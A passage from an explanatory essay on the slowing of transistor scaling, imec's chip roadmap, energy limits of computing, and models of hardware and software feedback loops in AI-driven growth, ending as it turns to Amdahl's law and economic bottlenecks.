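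Five technologies also provide only four handovers, and other fields have stalled for good. Jets replaced propellers, but airliners fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s. Engineers did build a supersonic airliner, but it cost too much to run. The technologies that could take over now are therefore better evidence about the next handover than past handovers are.

### Stacked transistors

Kurzweil expected the sixth technology to be computing in three dimensions, and the industry is moving in that direction. In May 2026 imec, a Belgian research institute that develops manufacturing methods with the major chipmakers, presented a roadmap that runs to about 2041. Its milestones have names such as A14 and A3, for 14 and 3 ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), but like "2 nm", these names are not actual measurements. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains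 that density depends on the size of the cell, the small standard block that engineers use to build logic circuits. A cell's width depends mainly on the spacing between transistor gates, and its height on how many wires have to run across it.

The table combines figures from that article and TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). The last column comes from multiplying spacing by height.

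| Generation | Expected | Gate spacing | Cell height | Cells per unit area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 ("2 nm") | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1× |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2× |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4× |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2× |

A 3.2-fold gain in about twelve years is one doubling every seven years. That is faster than the doubling every twelve years implied by TSMC's latest step, but the comparison overstates the roadmap's advantage, because the roadmap's figure covers only logic cells and on-chip memory shrinks more slowly. The old pace would have given a 64-fold gain in the same time.

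Nearly all of the gain comes from shorter cells. Gate spacing stays at about 42 nm from the A10 generation, around 2030, until A5. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) therefore describes the roadmap as a redefinition of Moore's law.

Imec plans to make cells much shorter by stacking transistors. Logic circuits use two complementary types of transistor, one that conducts when the gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. The two types now sit side by side, but a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) places one on top of the other. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* reports that Intel's experiments with this design shrank logic circuits by 30% to 50%, which would fit 1.4 to 2 times as much logic into the same area.

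The CFET exists, but only on a small scale. According to TrendForce, TSMC has demonstrated a test circuit of about 1,000 stacked transistors, whereas Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion. imec expects the CFET will probably debut with the A7 generation in the early 2030s, though that is uncertain. Chipmakers would first have to move the power supply to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Wccftech describes a later roadmap, in which A3 arrives in 2040. On that schedule, density would double about every eight years.

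Silicon becomes a problem at the end of the roadmap. A shorter channel also has to be thinner, or current leaks through it when the transistor is off. But imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* explains that charges move much less easily in silicon thinner than 10 nm, so the transistor carries too little current when it is on. The proposed replacements are crystals that form layers only a few atoms thick. They could extend the roadmap past A3, but nobody has made a chip with billions of transistors from them.

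Stacking also makes heat harder to remove. Two layers of transistors give off twice as much heat from the same area, unless each transistor uses less power. Luc Van den hove, then imec's chief executive, listed power and cost among several "walls" facing the industry and called for new ways to cool chips (imec).

### Moving data over shorter distances

For AI chips, getting data to the circuits is often a bigger problem than doing the arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists typical energy use for modern chips. (CMOS is the standard chip technology.) A calculation with 16-bit numbers takes about 150 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule). Fetching one bit from the main memory takes about 5,000 femtojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes more than 500 times as much energy as using it in one calculation.

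Chipmakers can reduce this cost by stacking whole chips. imec expects processors after 2030 to consist of several layers, each made with the process that suits it, so that only the densest logic needs the most expensive process. AI chips already sit next to their memory on a slab of silicon called an interposer, which does little more than carry signals. In the roadmap, the interposer gains its own memory, and the speed at which that memory delivers data rises 200-fold between A14 and A2, the generation planned for about 2041. That speed would double about every 20 months, slightly faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. However, it starts from a very low level, and the figure covers only this layer of memory.

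A wafer-scale chip avoids the problem differently. Manufacturers usually print many chips on a round silicon wafer and then cut it up. The American company Cerebras leaves most of the wafer in one piece and routes data around defective parts. Its 2024 chip has 4 trillion transistors, 50 times as many as an H100, on 57 times the area. Data can stay on the same piece of silicon, which makes some work much faster. But each transistor takes up as much silicon as before, so the method mainly brings a one-off gain in communication.

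Optical links could replace some of the wires. They carry data as pulses of light, which avoids the energy needed to charge a long wire, and imec's roadmap brings them into the chip package at the A10 generation. Optical computing also does the arithmetic with light, for instance by passing beams through components that dim them by set amounts, which suits the multiplications in a neural network. However, the results have to be converted back to electrical signals before a chip can store them or use them in logic operations, and the conversion uses up part of the energy saved. Imec's roadmap does not include optical processors.

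### How far chips are from the physical limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one, and physics requires the lost information to leave as heat. The minimum is

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes between 10^−16 and 10^−13 joules, or between 35,000 and 35 million times as much.

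Ordinary chips can't get all the way to the limit. Close to it, random heat motion would keep flipping bits, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage needs 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. They also count the energy for charging wires, which now probably exceeds the energy for switching transistors. The charging energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a chip at 0.1 volts instead of today's 0.7 would need 49 times less. But transistors leak badly at very low voltages, which ended Dennard scaling.

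Ho and colleagues assigned a plausible range to each of these quantities and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. Their central estimate is that conventional chips could become about 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

A factor of 207 is 7.7 doublings. That is a distance, and it doesn't determine how long the journey takes.

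| Pace of improvement | Time to become 207 times as efficient |
|---|---|
| One doubling every 7 years | 54 years |
| One doubling every 2.7 years, as with recent graphics processors | 21 years |
| First doubling in 2.7 years, each later one three-quarters as long as the last | just under 10 years |

How far computing is from its physical limits doesn't determine how fast it will improve. Research could become very slow long before it reaches any physical limit, because the remaining steps are too hard or too expensive. Automated research could also reach a limit quickly and then stop making progress. People sometimes confuse distance with speed when they cite Landauer's limit as proof that computing has enormous room to grow, or the end of transistor shrinking as proof that it has none.

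Energy efficiency also limits price-performance. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues calculate that running it for five years uses about $3,000 worth of electricity. If the chip were free, the buyer would still pay $3,000 instead of $33,000, so cheaper manufacturing alone could increase computing per dollar only 11-fold. Combined with a 207-fold gain in energy efficiency, the increase would be about 2,300-fold at constant electricity prices. At the recent rate of one doubling every two years, that would take 22 years.

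The ceiling applies only to conventional chips. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run its calculation backwards, so it doesn't have to erase bits and Landauer's minimum doesn't apply. It can also recover most of the energy stored in its transistors and wires instead of turning it into heat. This requires changing voltages gradually, which makes each circuit slower, and engineers would have to redesign chips so that signals arrive at the right times. Reversible computing is the one candidate that could remove the energy limit entirely, but imec's plans don't include it.

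### Two feedback loops in hardware

The technologies on the roadmap point to slow, steady exponential improvement as long as people develop them. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider what would happen if AI did the work, and they describe two feedback loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI makes chips better by doing the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns. The improved chips run more or better AI, which does more research. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories, and the additional chips run the AI that designs better robots.

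| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about 3 months) | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips (many months) | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building factories (years) | 80% | 10^5, or 10^14 with all the sun's energy |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and at 90% for all three loops. They call these numbers very rough, and the estimates leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

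The 65% for chip technology relies on the historical record, in which computing per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of hardware research. They expect fewer doublings with AI, because it would supply only the thinking and not the laboratories, but still more than one. The slowdown in density adds doubt. If TSMC's latest step is typical, returns measured by density have already fallen to roughly 0.8. The estimate of 10^6 also depends on getting close to Landauer's limit. Within today's technology they expect only about a hundredfold gain, in line with the figure of 207.

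The case for the chip-production loop is simpler. If robots can build everything needed to make robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chips in the same time. That alone gives steady exponential growth, exactly at the threshold. Any improvement in the robots pushes growth above the threshold, while scarcer raw materials slow it. In the past, better methods have more than made up for scarcer materials, which is the main support for the 80% figure.

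Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over software research first, then research on chip technology, and finally chip production. Software exists only on computers, and AI companies can record their own researchers' work and train on it. Chip research is more varied and needs physical experiments. Its specialists often pass on what they know in person, and they work at companies that don't develop AI. Chip production would require advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

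The delays differ even within chip technology. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, while a better printing machine takes far longer to develop and install. A new design also has little effect until there are many copies. Suppose that the stock of AI chips doubles every year, and a new design makes each chip twice as powerful. After a year of printing, half the chips still have the old design, so total compute is only 1.5 times what it would have been without the new one.

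### What AI contributes to chip design so far

Better chips have long powered better design software, as Chan and colleagues note, so the chip-technology loop already exists in a weak form. AI can now propose changes to the design too. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write variations of a program and automatic tests to score them. In 2025, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's upcoming TPUs, and engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But Google's ordinary design software also found the saving at a later stage, so AlphaEvolve only found it earlier.

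The same system had a clearer effect on software. It made a piece of code used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened their training by 1%. A program can be tested within minutes and used the same day, whereas a circuit has to wait for the next chip. The loop depends on how much sooner a chip designed with AI reaches the market, which neither result measures.

imec says that designing, validating and producing a chip still takes several years, while AI models change much faster. It considers it unsustainable to build a new chip for every new kind of AI. Faster design would help, but manufacturing research is harder to speed up because engineers learn by processing real wafers. One former imec employee, commenting on *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, explained that factories vary the settings of a process step by step, measure the results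 and pick the best combination. They guard these recipes closely, so AI companies have little such data to train on.

### When weak loops add up

Software and hardware research could together produce an explosion that neither could produce alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with a technological feedback loop, in which research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

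A simple case with two fields, software and hardware, shows how this works. Suppose that AI does all the research in both. The number of artificial researchers is proportional to the efficiency of the software times the computing power the hardware provides. Let each doubling of total research effort double software efficiency 0.6 times and hardware performance 0.7 times, so that both returns are below 1. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the one before.

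| What AI improves | Growth in researchers per doubling of total effort | Length of the next doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1.5× | 1.32 |
| Hardware only | 1.6× | 1.23 |
| Both | 2.5× | 0.81 |

Progress slows in the first two rows and speeds up in the last, where the two returns add up to 1.3. Progress speeds up whenever that sum is more than 1.

AI doesn't need to do all the research either. Under a standard assumption, research effort grows with the number of AI workers raised to the power of the share of tasks they do. The condition then becomes

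s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ > 1

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of software and hardware research that AI does, and r₁ and r₂ are the returns in each field. A field with high returns counts for a lot even if AI does little of its work. With full automation of software research and software returns of 0.8, the share of hardware research that AI has to do depends on the hardware returns as follows.

| Returns to hardware research | Share AI must do if it does all software research | Share AI must do if it does the same share of both |
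|---|---|---|
| 5 (the historical estimate) | 4% | 17% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 0.8 (TSMC's latest step) | 25% | 63% |

The full model gives similarly low thresholds because it uses the historical estimates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, that AI would have to do only 13% of tasks across the whole economy to make growth explosive. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold as automating one in the production of goods. In a simple simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years.

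If the slowdown of Moore's law has cut hardware returns from 5 to 0.8, the threshold in the last column rises from 17% to 63%. But density may be the wrong measure. The price-performance of Nvidia's chips rose by 41% a year, and if research effort grew by 7% a year, as it did across the industry up to 2014, returns would still be about 5. Research on AI chips has probably grown much faster than that, and some of Nvidia's gains can't be repeated, so the true figure should lie between 0.8 and 5. The conclusion depends more on this figure than on anything else in the calculation.

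Passing the threshold is also not enough for a noticeable explosion. If the two returns add up to 1.3 under full automation, growth becomes ten times as fast once research capacity has increased about 20,000-fold. If they add up to 1.05, research capacity has to increase 10^21-fold, which exceeds the 10^18-fold increase that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider physically possible for software and chip technology together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues acknowledge that growth just above the threshold could take many decades to become explosive.

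They also make a generous assumption about tasks, setting the elasticity of substitution between the tasks AI does and the tasks people do at exactly 1, so a shortage of human work never limits output. In the model, fast enough automation can make up for a lower elasticity, but some of the remaining hardware tasks involve construction sites and clean rooms, where automation is slow.

### Factories, machines, energy and robots

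Money is the most immediate constraint on making more chips. The cost of a leading-edge factory has long grown faster than the chip market, and imec still lists rapidly rising costs among the barriers facing the industry. Spending on AI has eased this constraint for now by funding the extra chips behind most of the recent growth in AI compute. Some of that growth probably came from factories switching from other products to AI chips, which they can do only once. After that, growth requires new factories, and investors will keep funding them only if spending on AI eventually becomes profitable.

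New factories take years to build. If each round of construction took two years and doubled the industry's capacity, the number of chips would grow as fast as transistor counts did under Moore's law. Growth would accelerate only if the rounds got shorter. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to find faster ways to build, and the loop could begin with the refitting of existing factories, but they still consider this loop the slowest to start.

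The printing machines take even longer than the buildings. ASML is the only company that makes machines for printing with extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require. In December 2023 it shipped Intel the first machine of a new generation that prints finer detail, and the first version meant for commercial production passed its acceptance tests two years later. imec expects the industry to need these machines for the A14 generation of chips in 2028. The A3 generation, due in 2038, may require machines that print even finer detail, which first appeared on an ASML roadmap in 2024. If demand suddenly rose, ASML couldn't make many more machines for some time, because its suppliers and the companies that make their equipment would have to expand first. AI could help by making more chips with existing machines, for example through designs that need fewer printing steps.

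Energy limits how far chip production can grow without better chips. In October 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, which would draw 0.77 gigawatts at full power. If that stock grew 100,000-fold without any gain in efficiency, it would draw 77 terawatts, about four times humanity's current energy use. A 207-fold gain in efficiency would cut this to less than 0.4 terawatts, roughly a tenth of the world's electricity supply. Growth on this scale therefore requires more efficient chips, which in turn have little effect until factories have made a lot of them.

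The chip-production loop also needs robots that can do nearly everything people do in mines, on building sites and in factories. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, the number of available workers would limit how fast the industry could expand. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite fruit flies as evidence that physical things can multiply quickly, since a population of flies and their brains can double in about a day. They concede that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. Flies also find their materials ready-made in rotting fruit, while a chip factory needs ultrapure silicon and thousands of specialised parts. The example shows that fast copying is physically possible, but it is little help in predicting when engineers could achieve it.

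These obstacles don't rule out a hardware-driven explosion, but they make a sudden one unlikely. In the most gradual scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find plausible, software and chip technology aren't enough to sustain acceleration, and AI progress starts no faster than it was between 2020 and 2024. Progress then speeds up as robots build more factories, until effective compute doubles within months. In another scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after a thousandfold gain, and progress takes off again only after a long industrial expansion.

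## What happened to computing and AI after transistor gains slowed

Clock speeds levelled off around 2005 and growth in transistor density slowed later, so there are now two decades of evidence on what happens when shrinking transistors brings smaller gains. In that time, the compute used for the leading AI models grew far faster than the pace of Moore's law, mainly because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer. The evidence is fairly good on what made up for the lost gains, but much weaker on whether the slowdown caused those changes. Nobody can observe a world in which transistors kept shrinking on schedule, and deep learning became a huge market during the same years.

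### Where the growth in training compute came from

From 2018 on, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of three causes. The number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of a run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. These rates multiply to 3.65 rather than 4.2 because many models lack a figure for at least one of the three. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

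A chip can get faster without denser transistors, so the last factor needs a further split. Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, lists what made a single Nvidia chip about 5,000 times as fast at running neural networks over twelve years:

- Shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 4, contributed up to 32-fold.
- Instructions that each do more work contributed 12.5-fold. For a simple 16-bit multiplication and addition, fetching the instruction and its data takes 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. For an instruction that multiplies small matrices, it takes about a fifth as much.
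- Better manufacturing, from the "28 nm" process to "4 nm", contributed up to threefold.
- Skipping multiplications by zero and making larger chips contributed twofold each.

A threefold gain over twelve years works out to 9.6% a year. If manufacturing also contributed 9.6% a year to the chips in Epoch AI's data, the other 29% came from design, shorter numbers and larger chips. The table shows one such year, starting from 100 units of training compute.

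| Source of growth | Factor for the year | Training compute afterwards | Share of the growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 169 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 259 | 33% |
| Better designs, shorter numbers and larger chips | 1.29 | 333 | 19% |
| Better manufacturing, including denser transistors | 1.10 | 365 | 7% |

Without any progress in manufacturing, training compute would still have grown more than threefold that year. If transistor density improved at the pace of TSMC's latest step, its share of that growth would be about 4%. Even if density accounted for every improvement in the chips themselves, its share would be only 27%.

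However, the 7% figure understates how much the growth depended on density. TSMC's move from "16 nm" to "7 nm" tripled the density of logic circuits, so the full move from "28 nm" to "4 nm" must have raised it by much more than a factor of three. Many of the extra transistors presumably went into the matrix circuits, which Dally counts under instructions. The accounts therefore credit designers with gains that also depended on denser chips.

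Higher spending accounts for an even larger share of the growth in newer figures. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Each dollar therefore bought about 1.43 times as much compute as the year before, and higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

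Most of the money passes through a few large companies. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, puts their combined capital spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, or 80% more than in 2025. Some of this spending is not for AI, and much of the rest goes to buildings and power. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates put worldwide spending on AI chips at about $120 billion in 2024 and $195 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars.

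### How the forecasts turned out

Eric Holloway made the clearest prediction that AI would stall. In *Will the End of Moore's Law Halt AI Progress?*, posted on the technology site Slashdot in January 2019, johnnyb wrote that Holloway believed Moore's law had driven AI more than advances in AI itself had, so AI's expansion would halt quickly once the law ended. Holloway called the point at which further investment stops being worthwhile "peak AI" and thought it might come soon.

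AI kept improving after transistor gains slowed, contrary to Holloway's prediction. Holloway was largely right that AI depended on computing power, but wrong to assume that computing power depended on Moore's law. Companies could buy more chips, and they were willing to spend more as AI improved. The record since 2019 is not a test of Holloway's other conclusion, that AI can't improve itself without limit.

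Some replies on Slashdot have held up no better. One reader argued that Moore's law had done so little for AI that its end would hardly matter, and asked whether any chatbot was better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Others said AI needed better algorithms, not more speed. Better algorithms did matter, but many of their gains appeared only in models trained with enormous amounts of compute.

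*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from around 2023, argued that AI progress would flatten out "quite soon", roughly at the level of a very intelligent person who remembered everything humanity knows. Its reasons were that Moore's law was ending, algorithms could improve only so far, and developers were already using most of the good text. It added that new knowledge would have to come from slow experiments in the real world.

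So far there is no sign of flattening. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the leading models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen more than twice as fast as those of models without reasoning. AI has also found some things people didn't know, such as a more efficient way to multiply matrices. In a reply to a comment, the post's author called the argument about algorithms the weakest, and it has held up badly. The argument about experiments has held up better, because models have improved most in areas where a computer can check the answer. The post's central claim, that AI won't overpower humanity overnight, is still untested.

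Forecasts of a boom in new designs were more accurate, though not in every respect. In 2017, Brooks predicted that a completely new form of computer would appear within five to ten years, so the forecast has about a year left. Today's AI runs on graphics processors and chips such as Google's TPU, both of which Brooks's article described as existing products. Engineers have improved them enormously, but they are not the unimagined machine Brooks hoped for. Brooks also thought that transistors had nearly reached the limit set by the size of atoms, and reported doubts about whether the industry could reach "5 nm" by 2021. TSMC has since moved on to "2 nm", but its transistors are larger than that name suggests, which partly explains why they could keep shrinking for longer than expected.

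Hennessy and Patterson expected new architectures to bring a decade of progress as fast as in the last golden age, when performance grew by 52% a year. That was a good forecast for AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chip grew by 69% a year between 2007 and 2025, only a little more slowly than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s. Part of that growth came before the forecast, but performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, according to Epoch AI. This measure multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers, so switching from 16 bits to 8 does not by itself count as an improvement.

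The newer gains have been uneven. Price-performance hardly moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Unlike in the 1990s, greater speed has also come with higher prices and power use. The launch price of Nvidia's best chip rose by 23% a year, and its power rating went from 171 watts to 1,100. Spending is concentrated on Nvidia despite the variety of designs. Epoch AI's data cover chips from six designers, but Nvidia's accounted for about 80% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Because the data count Google's and Amazon's own chips at what they cost those companies, Nvidia's share of spending looks larger than its share of computing power.

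A 2021 LessWrong essay disagreed with the pessimists for a different reason. It argued that density was still following its fifty-year trend, that stacking and new kinds of memory offered room for further gains, and that rich companies could buy much larger computers. Its follow-up, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, found a "stark lack of progress" in density since Apple's M1 chip of 2020. TSMC's "3 nm" generation had raised the highest chip density by only about 35%. It was too early to judge stacking, and there was little news of most of the promising new memory technologies.

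The essay's claim about money held up best. It discussed what a $10 billion training project could buy and called that sum a modest assumption. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The essay was therefore right that AI could keep scaling up, but it overstated its case about transistors.

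### Did the slowdown cause the move to AI chips?

Three explanations fit the broad outline of events. The slowdown may have pushed work from ordinary processors to graphics processors and AI chips. Demand from AI alone may have caused that shift. Or transistor density may have kept growing just fast enough to make the new chips and the new AI possible.

The timing counts against the slowdown in density as the original cause. By most measures, graphics processors appeared before the slowdown, and games had created a market for them while ordinary processors were still improving on schedule. Brooks thinks their manufacturers were lucky that the chips also suited neural networks.

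The end of rising clock speeds is a better candidate for the cause. In 2006, Nvidia replaced the separate graphics units on its chips with many identical cores that could do a wider range of work. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that makers of ordinary processors began putting several cores on a chip around the same time. Once a single core stopped getting much faster, anyone who needed more speed had to divide the work, and graphics processors were already built for that. This supports a version of the first explanation in which the cause is the failure of Dennard scaling rather than slower growth in density.

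The slowdown in density may still have encouraged later specialisation. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports that specialised chips made with an old "12 nm" process can outperform "7 nm" and "5 nm" technology on deep learning. A good design can be worth more than two generations of manufacturing, and its relative advantage grows when each generation brings smaller gains. This shows that specialisation was worthwhile, but not that it would have been a mistake under the old rate of shrinking, when a tenfold advantage was already enough to give a chip several years on the market.

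The argument that demand from AI drove changes in hardware rests on which features Nvidia added and when. Nvidia built 16-bit arithmetic into its chips in 2016 and matrix circuits in 2017, a few years after neural networks began winning image-recognition contests. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* quotes Dally as saying that demand from AI has been "setting the pace" for the hardware industry.

Slower transistor shrinking does not seem to have been enough on its own to bring better specialised hardware. Scientific computing faced the same slowdown as AI, but without the same growth in demand. The speed at which Nvidia's best chips do the 64-bit arithmetic used in large simulations peaked in 2022 and then fell, as the company gave the space to circuits for AI. No physical limit forced this choice, since AMD's best chip of 2025 does 64-bit arithmetic 63 times as fast as Nvidia's.

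This comparison is the strongest evidence that demand determined who got the new hardware. It shows that the slowdown wasn't enough by itself, but it doesn't refute the argument about incentives, which also implies that specialised chips will appear first in the largest markets.

Continued shrinking also mattered, but estimates of its contribution differ widely. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* examined 1,948 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021 and attributed almost all of their progress to transistor size and the number of cores. Dally credits manufacturing with at most a factor of 3 in the 5,000-fold gain. The two estimates can largely be reconciled. Epoch AI's limits are for 32-bit performance, where switching to shorter numbers doesn't help, and more cores require more transistors. Dally measures neural network speed with ever shorter numbers and counts the circuits that use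 the extra transistors separately from manufacturing. Rahman takes a middle position in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, crediting both higher transistor counts and specialised design for 36% annual growth in 16-bit speed.

IEEE Spectrum notes that each milestone in AI ran on a newer generation of chips. The network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest ran on "40 nm" chips, the Go program AlphaGo ran on "28 nm" chips, and the first ChatGPT was trained on "5 nm" chips. This is weak evidence that newer chips caused the advances, since AI companies would probably buy the newest chips anyway. Transistor density also isn't always the main constraint. In 2025, advanced packaging and fast memory, rather than the logic circuits, limited the production of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

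The most plausible explanation combines several causes. When clock speeds stopped rising, parallel chips became the main way to make computers faster. The games market had already funded the first good ones, and continued shrinking supplied the transistors they needed. AI then brought in enough money to redesign the chips around one kind of arithmetic. Slower growth in transistor density probably strengthened the incentive to redesign them, but the record can be explained without it. Even if that slowdown caused all the improvement in chip design, it would explain only about a fifth of the growth in training compute. Most of the growth came from spending, and companies would have had at least as much reason to spend if chips had improved faster.

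### How long money and electricity can last

Longer training runs will probably stop contributing first. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier gives more time for training, but it means committing to older chips and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of T years achieves an amount of useful work proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of hardware 1.35-fold. Together that is 4.05-fold, so g is ln 4.05, or 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, about 8.6 months. If chips stopped improving altogether, the best length would rise only to about 11 months.

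The longest training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and should reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute can grow only through more and better chips. These have increased it about 2.4-fold a year, so its doubling time would lengthen from about six months to nine and a half. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that the total stock of Nvidia computing power grows only about 2.3-fold a year, so developers would need a larger share of it. The leading companies used roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their share doubled every year, they would be using all of it within two years.

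Growth in the supply of new chips has already slowed. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI finds them statistically insignificant and thinks they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Funding is closer to a limit than one would expect from the chip figures. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. In October, The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* reported that construction had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. If the four largest spenders raised their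 budgets by 80% every year, they would spend nearly $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current US GDP. Spending growth will almost certainly slow before then unless AI starts to earn revenue on a similar scale.

Electricity supply would become a limit a little later. Human Progress quotes an Epoch AI study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, in which performance grew 2.5-fold a year while cost and power use doubled annually. Computing per watt therefore improved only 1.25-fold a year. On those trends, the leading machine of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need 9 gigawatts. All the world's AI now draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. A 9-gigawatt machine is conceivable, but if power use kept doubling every year, the leading machine of 2039 would need more electricity than the world now generates.

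Construction plans suggest that growth in the largest AI data centres will slow. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and is now equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. At that rate, it would reach the equivalent of about six million by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, one of the largest known projects, should have only 3.7 million by then. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so any data centre that surpasses Hyperion by that date probably has to be under construction already.

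Epoch AI still expects the main trends to continue through 2030. The table uses the rates from the worked year to show how growth in training compute would change as the sources of that growth ran out one after another.

| What is still growing | Growth per year | Time for a 100-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, length of runs and speed of chips | 3.6× | 3.6 years |
| Number and speed of chips | 2.4× | 5.3 years |
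| Speed of chips only | 1.4× | 13 years |
| Transistor density only, at the pace of TSMC's latest step | 1.06× | 82 years |

Rising spending has so far made up for most of the effect of slower transistor shrinking on AI. Once budgets stop growing, further increases in training compute will have to come from better chips, and chip designers can't keep getting more computing power by shortening numbers that are already down to 4 bits. The slowdown that Holloway expected to stop AI in 2019 could therefore affect AI much more in the 2030s than it has until now, unless AI has by then found other ways to improve its hardware or needs much less of it.

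## From faster computing to faster technology in general

Rapid progress in AI does not automatically spread to other technologies. A new drug takes chemistry, animal studies, clinical trials, a regulator's approval, a factory and doctors willing to prescribe it. A new power plant takes land, permits and years of construction. Faster computing and more capable AI shorten some of these steps but barely affect others. Whether an AI explosion becomes a technological explosion therefore depends on how much the slow steps delay the whole process.

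### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up part of a computation helps only as far as the other parts allow. The rule that carries his name applies to any process whose steps follow one another. If a fraction p of the original time goes into steps that become s times as fast, the whole process becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose that half of a ten-year research project consists of thinking and computing, and AI makes that half a million times as fast. Then S = 1 / (0.5 + 0.0000005), which is just under 2. The project now takes five years and about three minutes, and even infinitely fast thinking would save only the three minutes.

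However, the law concerns how long one project takes, not how many can run at once. If AI designs a hundred promising drugs instead of one, companies can test them side by side, and patients get more new drugs each year even though each trial takes just as long. AI could also predict which drugs will fail, so companies would waste fewer trials. Running projects side by side helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last one, and a hundred trials still need about a hundred times as many patients as one.

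### Weak links in the economy

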